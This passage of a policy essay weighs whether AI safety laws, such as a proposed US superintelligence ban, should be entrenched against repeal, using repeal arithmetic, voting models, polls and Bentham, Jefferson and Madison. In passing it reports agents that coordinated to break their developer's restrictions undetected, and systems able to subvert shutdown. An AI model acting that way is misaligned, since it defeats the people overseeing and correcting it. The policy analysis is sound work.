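Critics disagree about whether the change went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, so legislators should have loosened it more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement, while the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. When legislators vote, they may struggle to tell a justified delay from a mistaken one.

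The vote also shows how much premise 4 depends on how the voting rule is drafted. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, 423 members voted for the change and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. Supporters made up 88% of those who voted for or against, but a little under 65% if abstentions are included. A two-thirds rule would therefore have blocked the change only if it counted abstentions.

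A rule that protected the Act only against repeal wouldn't have applied, because Parliament was postponing part of the Act. To prevent such weakening, an entrenchment clause would also have to cover amendments and deadlines, but it would then block sensible repairs, such as waiting for a missing technical standard. Entrenchment makes open repeal by a narrow majority less likely, but it is much less reliable against large majorities and delay.

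### The arithmetic of repeated chances

A safeguard has to survive every election for as long as people need it. If a needed safeguard has a 5% chance of mistaken repeal in each electoral cycle, the chance of repeal within ten cycles is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If entrenchment cuts the chance per cycle to 1%, the chance over ten cycles falls to about 10%.

Entrenchment makes justified repeal harder in the same way. Suppose an ordinary majority has a 50% chance, in each four-year election cycle, of repealing a safeguard that turns out to be useless. The expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.5, or two cycles, which is eight years. If entrenchment reduces the chance to 10%, the expected wait is ten cycles, or 40 years.

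The table shows how both errors develop under these assumptions.

| Electoral cycles | Needed safeguard repealed, ordinary law | Needed safeguard repealed, entrenched law | Useless safeguard still in force, ordinary law | Useless safeguard still in force, entrenched law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 0.1% | 35% |
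| 50 | 92% | 39% | almost 0% | 0.5% |

Keeping a useless safeguard only delays the benefits of the technology, as long as repeal remains possible. Repealing a needed safeguard can be a permanent mistake, because a developer may take the dangerous step before anyone restores it. This difference favours making safeguards harder to repeal, but not impossible. Under an unamendable clause, the mistake of keeping a useless safeguard could be permanent too.

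A long delay can still do great harm. The extra eight cycles would mean 32 more years of the deaths that Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent. In the earlier worked example, if each period is one electoral cycle and every mistaken repeal leads to the loss, entrenchment over ten cycles is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about 1,300. It would therefore be worthwhile for a loss of 10,000 but not for a loss of 100.

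A mistaken repeal can sometimes be reversed. Suppose people restore the safeguard after one cycle, and the chance that a developer takes the dangerous step in the meantime is one in four. The chance of a final loss is then 1.25% per cycle, or about 12% over ten cycles, compared with 40% if every mistaken repeal were final. The one-in-four figure is invented, and the real chance would depend mostly on whether a developer was ready to act when the law changed.

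The calculation also treats the chance of repeal as the same in every cycle, which is unlikely. If complacency raises it steadily from 1% in the first cycle to 10% in the tenth, the chance of repeal over all ten cycles is about 43%, and most of that risk comes in the last five. Legislators may be unsure how secure a safeguard is. Suppose it is equally likely to be completely secure or to face a 10% chance of repeal per cycle. The average chance in the first cycle is 5%, as before, but the chance over ten cycles is about 33%, because surviving the early votes is a sign that the safeguard is secure.

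The benefit of entrenchment depends on how long the danger lasts. If an entrenched safeguard has a 1% chance of repeal per cycle, its cumulative chance of repeal takes about 50 cycles to reach the level that an ordinary law reaches in ten. Entrenchment therefore makes early repeal less likely but doesn't make the safeguard permanent. That may be enough if researchers eventually learn to control the systems the safeguard forbids. If they need only two cycles, an ordinary law has a 90% chance of lasting that long, and an entrenched one has a 98% chance.

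### Voting on a step that can't be undone

So far, the chance of repeal has been an assumption. In Messner and Polborn's voting model, which gave some support to a two-thirds rule for repeal, the outcome of a vote depends on what each voter expects to gain. One of their examples is a country deciding whether to adopt the euro, where voters are unsure at first how much they would gain, learn more over time, and may not be able to leave afterwards.

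The model has two periods. In each period that the project runs, every voter pays a cost c, between 0 and 1, and some voters also receive a benefit of 1. At the first vote, all voters know c and whether they would benefit in the first period, but not whether they would in the second. If enough of them approve the project, it runs for both periods and nobody can stop it. Otherwise, they learn whether they would benefit in the second period and vote again. Approval requires the same number of votes each time.

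In the symmetric case, each voter independently has a 50% chance of benefiting in each period, and the project's cost, c, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If a good project has a cost of 0.2, someone who wouldn't benefit at first loses 0.2 in the first period but expects to gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in the second, so approving it now is worth 0.1 to them. In a large electorate under simple majority rule, a postponed project has about a 50% chance of passing later, so waiting is worth about 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Because that is more than 0.1, this voter helps to block a project that is good for almost everyone.

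With a bad project, voters make the opposite mistake. If the cost is 0.8, someone who benefits at first gains 0.2 and then expects to lose 0.3, so approving the project is worth −0.1 to them. But if it may pass later anyway, waiting is worth about −0.15. The voter therefore approves a project they expect to harm even themselves, because waiting risks the later loss without the early gain.

| Project and voter | Approve now | Wait, simple majority | Wait, two thirds |
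|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 0.2, no benefit at first | 0.1 | 0.15 | about 0 |
| Cost 0.8, benefits at first | −0.1 | −0.15 | about 0 |

A two-thirds rule corrects both mistakes. In a large electorate, close to half the voters will benefit in the second period, so a postponed project has almost no chance of getting two thirds of the votes. Voters therefore gain about nothing by waiting, so the first voter approves the good project and the second rejects the bad one.

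A higher threshold also blocks some projects that would have been worthwhile. Messner and Polborn prove that in the symmetric case the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 63.6%) and two thirds, apart from rounding to a whole number of voters. Simple majority is the best rule when people must decide once and for all, but the worst when they can wait, even compared with unanimity.

With more than five voters, the best rule for a single final vote gives a higher average payoff than the best rule when voters can postpone the decision. This gives little reason to make a decision about an AI step permanent, because the gap shrinks toward zero as the number of voters grows and would hardly matter in a national electorate. The gap also disappears if the threshold can differ between the two votes, in which case the first threshold should be close to a simple majority and the second at least 7/11.

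That pair of thresholds resembles entrenchment. A legislature would decide by roughly a simple majority whether to permit an irreversible step now, and if it declined, a later legislature would need a larger majority to permit it. Messner and Polborn doubt that most governments could apply such a rule, because it would be hard to tell whether a later proposal was new or an old one presented differently.

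The model supports a higher threshold for taking an irreversible step, but irreversibility is only part of the reason. Messner and Polborn also consider projects that people may be able to end after the first period, and the best threshold is still between 7/11 and 3/4. In that version, ending a project takes as many votes as starting one, so a government that applied the rule to AI could find it hard to withdraw a system that had turned out badly.

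The model also omits most of the things that might cause a mistaken repeal. Its voters are uncertain about their own future gains, but they know the project's cost, and nobody faces a catastrophe. They correctly forecast each other's votes, so they can't become complacent, and no company lobbies them. The same people vote in both periods, whereas the argument for entrenchment is about binding different people later.

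The best threshold also depends on how much voters still have to learn about their own interests. If people already know whether they will gain or lose, simple majority is again the best rule. Shareholders in AI companies may know this quite well, while most other people probably don't. The voters in the model also choose a threshold before they know which projects will come up, whereas legislators who add a two-thirds clause to a ban they have just passed already know which side it will help.

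### Voters and their representatives

Current American opinion shows little sign that later majorities are likely to abandon AI safeguards. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center, released in October. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly.

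Other polls had similar results. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans said "too quickly" in February and 2% said "too slowly". A YouGov poll (2026) in May and June found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents also thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Voters also seem less worried about competition with China than Trump is. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. When Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development.

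These answers don't show that voters would defend any particular safeguard. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still vote to repeal a law that has made medicine or electricity more expensive. Respondents to the Fox News poll disagreed about who should regulate AI, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. The polls also come from a year of unusual public concern about AI and can't show what people will think after 20 quiet years.

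Still, they suggest that elected officials are the more immediate threat to safeguards. A president or a legislative majority can weaken an AI rule that most voters would keep, because few people choose a candidate on that issue alone. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, so many of them may think changing their vote wouldn't help.

If the danger is that legislators will repeal a safeguard most voters want to keep, a referendum on repeal is a better remedy than a bar on repeal. Legislators could still propose to remove a safeguard, but it would stay in force unless a majority of voters agreed. In California, legislators already need voters' approval to repeal a law passed by ballot initiative, unless the initiative allows repeal without it. The United States has no national referendum, and creating a binding one would require a constitutional amendment.

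A referendum might also obstruct justified repeal less. Suppose legislators vote for mistaken repeal in 5% of cycles and for justified repeal in 50%, as before. If voters approve one in five of the mistaken repeals and four in five of the justified ones, the chances of repeal in each cycle fall to 1% and 40%. A needed safeguard is then as well protected as under the entrenched law in the table, but the expected wait to remove a useless one is two and a half cycles instead of ten.

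Those figures rest on the assumption that voters can usually tell a justified repeal from a mistaken one. Voters may judge this fairly well when legislators are giving in to a lobby or undoing a rival's work, since voters have less reason to do either. They are less likely to judge well when legislators repeal a safeguard out of complacency, because voters may have become complacent too.

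## The case for keeping safeguards correctable

The arithmetic of repeal mostly assumed that a needed safeguard works. But legislators have to write safeguards before anyone knows exactly where the danger lies, so premise 2, that safeguards lower the probability of an irreversible loss, may be true of some and false of others. If a safeguard turns out badly, supporters of entrenchment rely on premise 5, that keeping a bad safeguard does less harm than repealing a good one. Opponents dispute both premises, starting from the fact that lawmakers make mistakes.

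### Errors that show only in use

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the classic attack on irrevocable laws in an 1824 book on political fallacies. He argued mainly that legislators can find out what their country needs this year, but can make only a "rough and almost random guess" about what it will need in ten years. An irrevocable law therefore lets people who couldn't have known the facts decide for people who can examine them. If each century's legislators have to obey those of the century before, eventually nobody legislates at all.

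Bentham thought the phrase "old times" misleads people. An old person has more experience than a young one, but an earlier generation has less experience than a later one, so he called the wisdom of our ancestors "the wisdom of the cradle". Nobody consults ancestors about how to navigate a ship or treat a disease. Bentham suspected that politicians consult them about law because somebody profits from the old rule. Supporters of a good law can defend it on its merits without arguing that nobody may change it.

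One of Bentham's examples is the union of England and Scotland. The treaty protected the Scottish church because English members would outnumber Scottish ones in the new House of Commons by 513 to 45. English churchmen then obtained matching protection for the Church of England, which didn't face that danger. The jurist William Blackstone later argued that reforming the Church of England without its clergy's consent would endanger the union. Licensed AI companies could similarly use an entrenched licensing rule to protect themselves long after it had stopped protecting anyone else.

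Schwartzberg's *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007) follows the argument from ancient Athens onward. Democrats since then have been proud of their power to change their laws, but have repeatedly tried to restrict it. Schwartzberg finds four defences of that power, based on innovation, deliberate lawmaking by parliaments, human fallibility and democratic participation. Schwartzberg associates the defence from fallibility with the American founding, and introduces it with Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that Americans had the privilege of making "repairable mistakes".

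In the book's conclusion, Schwartzberg argues that entrenchment has often protected narrow interests and injustice. The US constitutional clause that shielded the import of enslaved people until 1808 is an obvious example. Entrenchment may also make errors harder to notice by encouraging people to see a rule and its authors as infallible. After 30 years under an entrenched AI ban, officials might treat its definition of danger as settled and stop looking for dangers outside it. Schwartzberg is writing about irrevocable laws, so these criticisms apply less strongly to a law that a two-thirds vote can change.

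The political theorist Stephen Holmes argues that constitutions became entrenched because people make mistakes, and that constitutions contain the main mechanisms of political self-correction. This is a good reason to entrench elections or a free press, which help people find and repair bad laws, but a much weaker reason to entrench a particular AI policy, which people may need to repair.

### Why repairs to an entrenched rule tend to be small

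A two-thirds rule permits repairs, unlike the immutable laws Bentham complained about, but Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, finds that it can still block large ones. Suppose a tax rate is 1%, and the three legislators who can change it would prefer 2%, 10% and 20%. By majority vote they can raise it to 10%. If they must be unanimous, they need the legislator who wants 2%, who will reject any rate of 3% or more. The more votes a change requires, the more reformers depend on people who are nearly content with the existing law, and those people will accept only a slight change.

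The same thing could happen to an AI safeguard. Suppose a law bans any system that matches people at more than 10% of a standard list of tasks. Researchers then learn that many systems above that limit are safe, and seven legislators now favor limits of 12%, 15%, 20%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Each votes for whichever proposal is closer to the limit they favor.

| Votes needed to change the limit | Highest limit that can last |
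|---|---|
| Four of seven | 50% |
| Five of seven | Just under 30% |
| Six of seven | Just under 20% |
| All seven | Just under 14% |

All seven legislators think the limit is too low, and most want at least 50%. But under a rule that requires close to a two-thirds majority, they still can't raise it above 30%.

This result depends on their disagreement. If all seven had come to favour limits between 45% and 55%, they could agree on 50% even under a unanimity rule. Gilbert similarly finds that legislators can make a large correction when opinion jumps, but only small ones when it drifts. An obvious drafting blunder would therefore be fairly easy to repair, but a definition that gradually goes out of date would be harder to fix because some legislators will always think it is nearly right.

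When opinion keeps drifting in one direction, the law may change often without catching up. Gilbert calls this entrenchment failure. Changing the Texas constitution, for example, takes a supermajority in the legislature and a popular vote. In 2007 Texans amended it to allow property-tax relief for totally disabled veterans. They extended the relief to some surviving spouses in 2011, to some partially disabled veterans in 2013, and in 2015 to spouses whom the 2011 amendment had missed.

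The direct evidence for Gilbert's theory is limited. Gilbert and a co-author found 37 cases in which American voters faced two conflicting ballot proposals that differed in how far they would move the law. The more modest proposal got more votes in 24. If the two proposals in each case were equally likely to get more votes, a result at least this favourable to the theory would occur about one time in twenty. These cases come from popular votes, and nobody can observe all the proposals that legislators would have passed under a different rule. The model's logic is sound, but the size of the effect in a real legislature is uncertain.

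It would also be hard to predict how tightly a given entrenchment rule will bind. Alabama and Japan both require a popular majority to amend their constitutions, along with 60% of legislators in Alabama and two thirds in Japan. Yet Alabama has averaged about eight amendments a year, while Japan had made none when Gilbert wrote. One possible explanation is that Alabamans agree with one another more than the Japanese do. A legislature that entrenched an AI rule would have to guess how divided its successors will be.

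In *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (2019), Gilbert considers what it costs people to adjust to a new law. If the cost grows with the size of the change, the case for entrenchment is stronger than scholars had realised, because majorities may change laws too readily. But if the cost is fixed, entrenchment can block reform altogether. Suppose any new AI testing scheme costs 5 to set up, however much it improves on the old one. A thorough reform that gains 20 is worth making. But if a two-thirds rule permits only a modest reform that gains 3, people are better off keeping the outdated scheme.

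### An entrenched definition of superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, is an example of what legislators might have to repair. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

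Nobody could develop or deploy either kind of system. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of forbidden systems. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

The sponsors' documents differ on which systems to ban. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), describes a ban on systems that "surpass" human intelligence, which would leave out a system that only matched it. The announcement also extends the ban to systems that can subvert shutdown commands, whereas in the summary the agency would remove that ability from a system, which need not be banned for having it. Axios reported that the full text wasn't yet public. Drafters can still settle these differences before a vote, but the differences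 show that the choice of verb can change which systems are banned.

If Congress found a way to entrench the definition in the summary, it might turn out to cover systems that people already use. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model, Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. If a court agreed with Brockman, the ban would cover Astra, and the agency would have to supervise its destruction.

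Some supporters would welcome a ban that covers systems like the OpenAI agents described in the announcement from Sanders's office. The announcement says that more than 1,000 of these agents coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Banning such systems is a mistake only if people could have used them safely.

If the "match or exceed" threshold in the definition is a mistake, an ordinary Congress could change it to "greatly exceed" in one short bill. If the definition were entrenched, officials would have to shut down useful systems or quietly ignore the law. Bentham observed that when European governments declared parts of their constitutions immutable, they later violated those parts openly or covertly, and each breach became an excuse for ignoring better laws. Similarly, prosecutors who had overlooked one forbidden model would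 find it harder to act against a more dangerous one.

The definition could also miss dangerous systems. Sanders's office warns that AI has helped create new viruses and might help someone make a weapon that kills tens of millions. A specialised tool for designing viruses might do nothing else well, so it wouldn't match people across a broad range of tasks or be able to plan how to disempower humanity. A person could still use it to cause a catastrophe.

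This gap is less serious than it looks, because a later Congress could pass an ordinary law against virus-design tools without changing the entrenched ban. The Act's proposed agency would also monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities. Entrenching a prohibition normally stops later majorities from loosening it but still lets them prohibit more. An excessive ban is therefore harder to correct than an inadequate one, unless the entrenched text also limits what else Congress may forbid.

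Third, the ban might obstruct safety research. Bostrom expects this research to speed up once researchers have an AGI system to examine, because they could test its behaviour under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He calls this a "safety windfall", and a ban on development would prevent it. Supporters can reply that somebody would have to build the dangerous system first, which is what they want to prevent. Their reply is much weaker if the definition also covers existing models, since researchers could then lose access to the systems they most need to understand.

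Even research that the law permits could suffer. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with short invented stories. In one, an outdated law requires a safety researcher to fix a model's trouble recognising faces, leaving no time to investigate abilities that seem much more alarming. In another, a regulator refuses computing power for a harmless study of how models work while approving requests from large AI companies and arms manufacturers. The stories show how a rule can reduce safety by using up the time of the people who work on it, a cost that a legislature could easily overlook, but they are not evidence that regulators would behave this way.

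### How quickly a yardstick ages

Drafters could try to avoid disputes over human-level performance by using a test score, but such a threshold might not last long. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, its hardest level, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

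In July 2025, a legislator might have thought that a score of 50% would be a reliable sign of superhuman ability and was years away. AI passed it within 14 months, which is less time than a single Congress lasts. The score also stopped being informative, because a model that solves 97.6% of the problems would score almost the same as a far more capable one that solves them all. Raising the threshold therefore wouldn't fix the law. Legislators would need a new test, which is the kind of large change that Gilbert expects entrenchment to obstruct.

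Vaguer wording lasts longer, because a term like "human cognitive performance" still has meaning when every current test is obsolete, but someone has to decide how it applies to each new model. Schwartzberg argues that entrenchment at best moves legal change from legislatures to courts. Gilbert notes that U.S. Supreme Court justices decide by simple majority, so they can make larger changes than a legislature under a two-thirds rule. Judges who may know little about AI could therefore change an entrenched but vague definition quite often.

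In the United States, a constitutional amendment would make the problem worse. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* argues that every current proposal to amend the US Constitution is doomed to fail. Adding an AI ban would therefore probably take a disaster or some other extraordinary event, and removing a mistaken definition from it would take another. Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, describes the power of amendment as the key that lets citizens unlock restraints they have placed on themselves, but Americans can seldom use that power.

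### People who die before a cure

A badly drafted ban may only waste time and money, in which case premise 5 still holds. The premise is harder to defend if the ban does irreversible harm, and the most obvious such harm is death. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. A patient who waits for a safer operation may die before it becomes available.

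At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and only the lives of existing people count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by about 7.5 points. It seems likely that superintelligence would need years to deliver its cures or would prevent only some of the deaths, and in either case the thresholds would be lower.

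The usual reply is that a delay eventually ends, while extinction is permanent. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), adds that Bostrom's calculation sets aside future people and also ignores much of what living people care about. Häggström suspects that most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life if it carried even a small risk of killing everyone. Häggström also wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. If a narrow majority in one country repealed a ban, that would fall far short of this standard.

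Bostrom concedes part of this. In a later comment, Bostrom declined to endorse a view that counts only existing people as the correct one.

The reply that delay is finite assumes that somebody will end the delay. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps resolving to jump in a minute from now. The people in charge might usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors might feel the same. He thinks a ban is more likely to last if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. This is awkward for supporters of entrenchment, who would probably need such a movement to win a supermajority.

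One of Bostrom's models supports keeping safeguards correctable, even for someone who cares greatly about future people. In the model, developers test a system repeatedly, and each test fails with a probability equal to the system's risk of causing a catastrophe. The best policy sets no fixed launch date, but allows an early launch if the tests keep passing and a longer delay if they keep failing. Bostrom stresses that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal a safeguard can prevent a legislature from acting on good results.

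But good results may be weak evidence. A system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes five such tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 33% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would still see about a one-in-three chance of the higher risk after five passes. A majority eager for repeal might treat those passes as proof of safety.

### A less careful rival

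A ban can also raise the risk of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Bostrom warns that work might continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or in military programmes exempt from the ban. In one story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an American shutdown sends researchers abroad. Within a few years the danger returns, and governments that care less about safety now control AI development.

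A ban can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on how rivals respond. Suppose that, unless Congress bans it, a careful American company will build a system that has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Congress does ban it, a less careful foreign rival may build the system instead, and the rival's version would have a 10% chance of causing one. The ban lowers the overall risk only if the rival is less than 50% likely to build it. If that likelihood is 20%, the risk falls to 2%, but if it is 80%, the risk rises to 8%.

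Under the test for entrenchment, keeping a bad safeguard only deprived people of a benefit. Here it raises the chance of catastrophe, so the large loss, L, appears on both sides of the test. Suppose Congress thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival will slow down, in which case the ban cuts the risk by three percentage points, and a 30% chance that it won't, in which case the ban adds three points. The ban is worth enacting because it lowers the risk by 1.2 points on average. If a later Congress could always identify and promptly repeal a ban that had backfired, the average reduction would be 2.1 points.

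Later majorities aren't that reliable. But even if they failed to repeal a harmful ban half the time, an ordinary ban would still do better than an unrepealable one, as long as they repealed a useful ban less than about one time in five. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that repeal comes before the rival finishes. Still, it shows that a large L doesn't automatically favour entrenchment if the safeguard itself might increase the danger.

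Supporters reply that a ban that is easy to repeal may encourage the rival to keep developing AI. A government that expects Congress to restart development next year has little reason to stop its own, while a more durable American commitment might persuade it to. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing developers and find that in some conditions the developers race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Commitment devices can improve outcomes in some of the environments they study. Entrenchment might serve as one, but only if the rival would rather avoid a race than win it unopposed.

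Sanders and Casar would try to avoid the problem by making it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. If every capable country joined and obeyed, no rival could take the lead. Governments would then need the power to check for cheating, which carries its own risks.

### Enforcement that becomes permanent rule

Bostrom writes that a pause could lead to a strong system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarian rule. The danger is greatest if enforcers need to know what everyone's computers are doing. Governments already control uranium, which people often compare to AI chips, but uranium is easier to monitor without invading people's privacy. Large quantities of it have few uses besides weapons and electricity, and inspectors can watch the fuel without watching the households that use the power. AI chips do many kinds of work, and there is no proven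 way to pick out all the dangerous uses while leaving the others private.

A government could use such powers against its opponents, perhaps by denying them access to computing or monitoring how they use it. If it also had AI able to replace officials and soldiers, it might achieve the kind of lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described. Keeping the safeguards by mistake would then be as final as repealing them by mistake, because people would still be alive to see the error but would have lost the power to correct it.

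A narrow ban needs much less power than control of all computing, because inspectors can visit a few huge buildings instead of monitoring everyone's computers. In one arrangement Bostrom describes, the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a limited time, and inspectors would check that the biggest AI centres were idle. A ban that also applied to the government would deny would-be autocrats some of the AI they would need to make their rule permanent. An exemption for national security would remove that protection, and Bostrom thinks such exemptions increase the risk of a coup.

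A narrow ban may not stay narrow. If the computing needed to build a forbidden system halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary offices and universities, or accept that the ban no longer worked. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until people can build dangerous systems on consumer hardware. The reply that a narrow ban is safe therefore weakens the longer entrenchment keeps the ban in force.

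This risk belongs in the test for entrenchment as a further cost. Let A be the loss from permanent authoritarian rule. Entrenchment now pays only when

p × L × (fall in mistaken repeals) > (1 − p) × B × (rise in mistaken retentions) + A × (rise in the chance of permanent authoritarian rule).

The last bracket includes only the risk that entrenchment adds, because an ordinary ban also needs enforcers. In the earlier example with a loss of 10,000, entrenchment avoided an expected loss of 40 and added one of 0.72. If permanent authoritarian rule is as bad as that loss, A is also 10,000, and entrenchment stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of such rule by about 0.4 percentage points. If it is half as bad, the limit is about 0.8 points.

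Nobody can estimate probabilities that small with any confidence. Requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal a ban that involves occasional visits to data centres might add almost nothing to the risk of authoritarian rule. A constitutional amendment that gave a permanent agency access to everyone's computing could plausibly add more than 0.4 points, and that access would be very hard to take away.

### What correction can't repair

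The best reply to the argument from fallibility is that someone must survive a mistake to correct it. Bentham thought people learn more from their ancestors' follies than from their wisdom, and that they get "from the severest disaster, the most useful warning". That is true of a bank failure or a flood, after which the survivors can write better rules, but extinction would leave nobody to heed the warning or amend the law.

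Entrenching a safeguard can protect better than keeping it correctable. If a legislature knew that its safeguard was the only thing preventing extinction, and would remain so, it should make the safeguard as hard to repeal as it could. But legislatures don't know this when they draft a safeguard, and they may entrench one that covers the wrong systems or helps a reckless rival.

Premise 5 is therefore plausible for some safeguards and doubtful for others. If legislators wrongly cap the size of training runs, and inspectors can check compliance at a few sites, the main harm is delay for as long as the cap lasts. If they wrongly require a worldwide licence for every advanced chip, they may give somebody the power to block the requirement's repeal.

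## Whether a present majority has the right to bind later ones

Premise 6 is that a present majority may rightly bind later ones. It could be false even if the other five premises are true, because a rule can be good for people without anyone having the right to impose it on them. Even a legislature with an excellent safeguard would owe later voters an explanation of why people they never elected should overrule them.

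### Jefferson and Madison

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that no generation has the right to bind later ones. He wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it. If landowners could run up debts that bound everyone who later held the land, they could use up the income of several generations, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of whole societies, so one generation has no more right to bind the next than one independent nation has to bind another.

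Jefferson concluded that every law and constitution expires after about 19 years, because by then most of the adults who were alive when it took effect have died. He based this length of a generation on a French table of deaths by age, from which he calculated that half the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He expected the objection that people who can repeal a law are as free as if it had expired. He answered that the power of repeal is "not an equivalent", because factions, bribery and unequal representation keep majorities from getting what they want. Few opponents of entrenchment would go this far, since Jefferson's view implies that even an ordinary AI statute would lose its authority after 19 years unless people enacted it again.

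Supporters of safeguards can also draw on the letter. Jefferson wanted France to declare in its new constitution that neither the legislature nor the nation itself could borrow more than it could repay within 19 years. He was therefore willing to restrain a present majority for the sake of later generations. A majority that allowed a step leading to extinction would take far more from those generations than any debt could. But by Jefferson's reasoning, the restraint would also lapse after 19 years, and the next generation would have to adopt it again.

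In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. They also inherit what the dead have added to it, and they owe something in return. Some debts benefit later people as well as the living, such as those taken on to fight off a conqueror whose rule would have lasted for generations. Madison thought the United States' debt at the time might even be mainly for the benefit of later people. He considered such obligations fair as long as later people didn't owe more than they had received. He also worried that if every law lapsed on a fixed date, most property rights would lapse too, and people would fight over what should replace them. He therefore preferred the usual doctrine that people tacitly accept inherited laws unless they object.

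Madison's test of fair accounts favours a safeguard that works, since people who would otherwise have died owe it nearly everything they have. A useless safeguard fails the test because it burdens later people without benefiting them. Applying the test therefore requires knowing whether the safeguard works, which the two sides usually disagree about. Tacit assent helps even less, because Madison inferred it only "where no positive dissent appears", and a 60% vote for repeal is positive dissent even if it fails under a two-thirds rule.

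Madison's argument about majority rule itself was stronger. He thought that a majority's power to bind a minority comes from an agreement people made because it was convenient, and that they could have required a larger proportion. If so, a two-thirds rule isn't wrong in itself. Consent also can't be the only test of legitimacy. In an article in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2016), Shai Agmon shows that Jefferson's own scheme would fail such a test, because people who reached voting age just after a law's renewal, and people who voted against it, would live under a law they had never accepted.

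### Ulysses at the mast

Supporters of entrenchment can also answer Jefferson by arguing that a people may bind itself. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him, however hard he begs. The ropes help him carry out his plan by stopping him from doing what he would want to do under the spell.

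The political theorist Jon Elster used this story to explain precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). As Rothwell (2025) recounts in *Ulysses Rebound*, Elster suggested that regular elections could be an electorate's way of "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly compared a constitution to Peter, when sober, binding himself for when he is drunk. On this view, legislators who entrench an AI safeguard while thinking clearly protect the country from repealing it during a later boom, when the profits from repeal might overwhelm everyone's judgement.

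Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. Kis (2009) gives part of the answer in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, where he explains that a collection of individuals can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If people could reopen the voting rules in every dispute, they would never get to the dispute itself. Some constraints therefore make democracy possible, and a state's founders have good reason to protect them even if their successors will be perfectly rational.

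Like Holmes's point about self-correction, this supports entrenching elections more than entrenching an AI ban. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that settling on a procedure isn't precommitment in the proper sense, because it isn't meant to rule out any particular decision. An AI ban is meant to rule out a particular decision, so its supporters need the comparison with Ulysses to be valid.

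### Waldron's objection

Waldron thinks the comparison fails. In Kis's account, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ulysses may bind himself because he foresees a lapse. He is sane now, he will be out of his mind when he hears the song, and he wants his sane decision to prevail.
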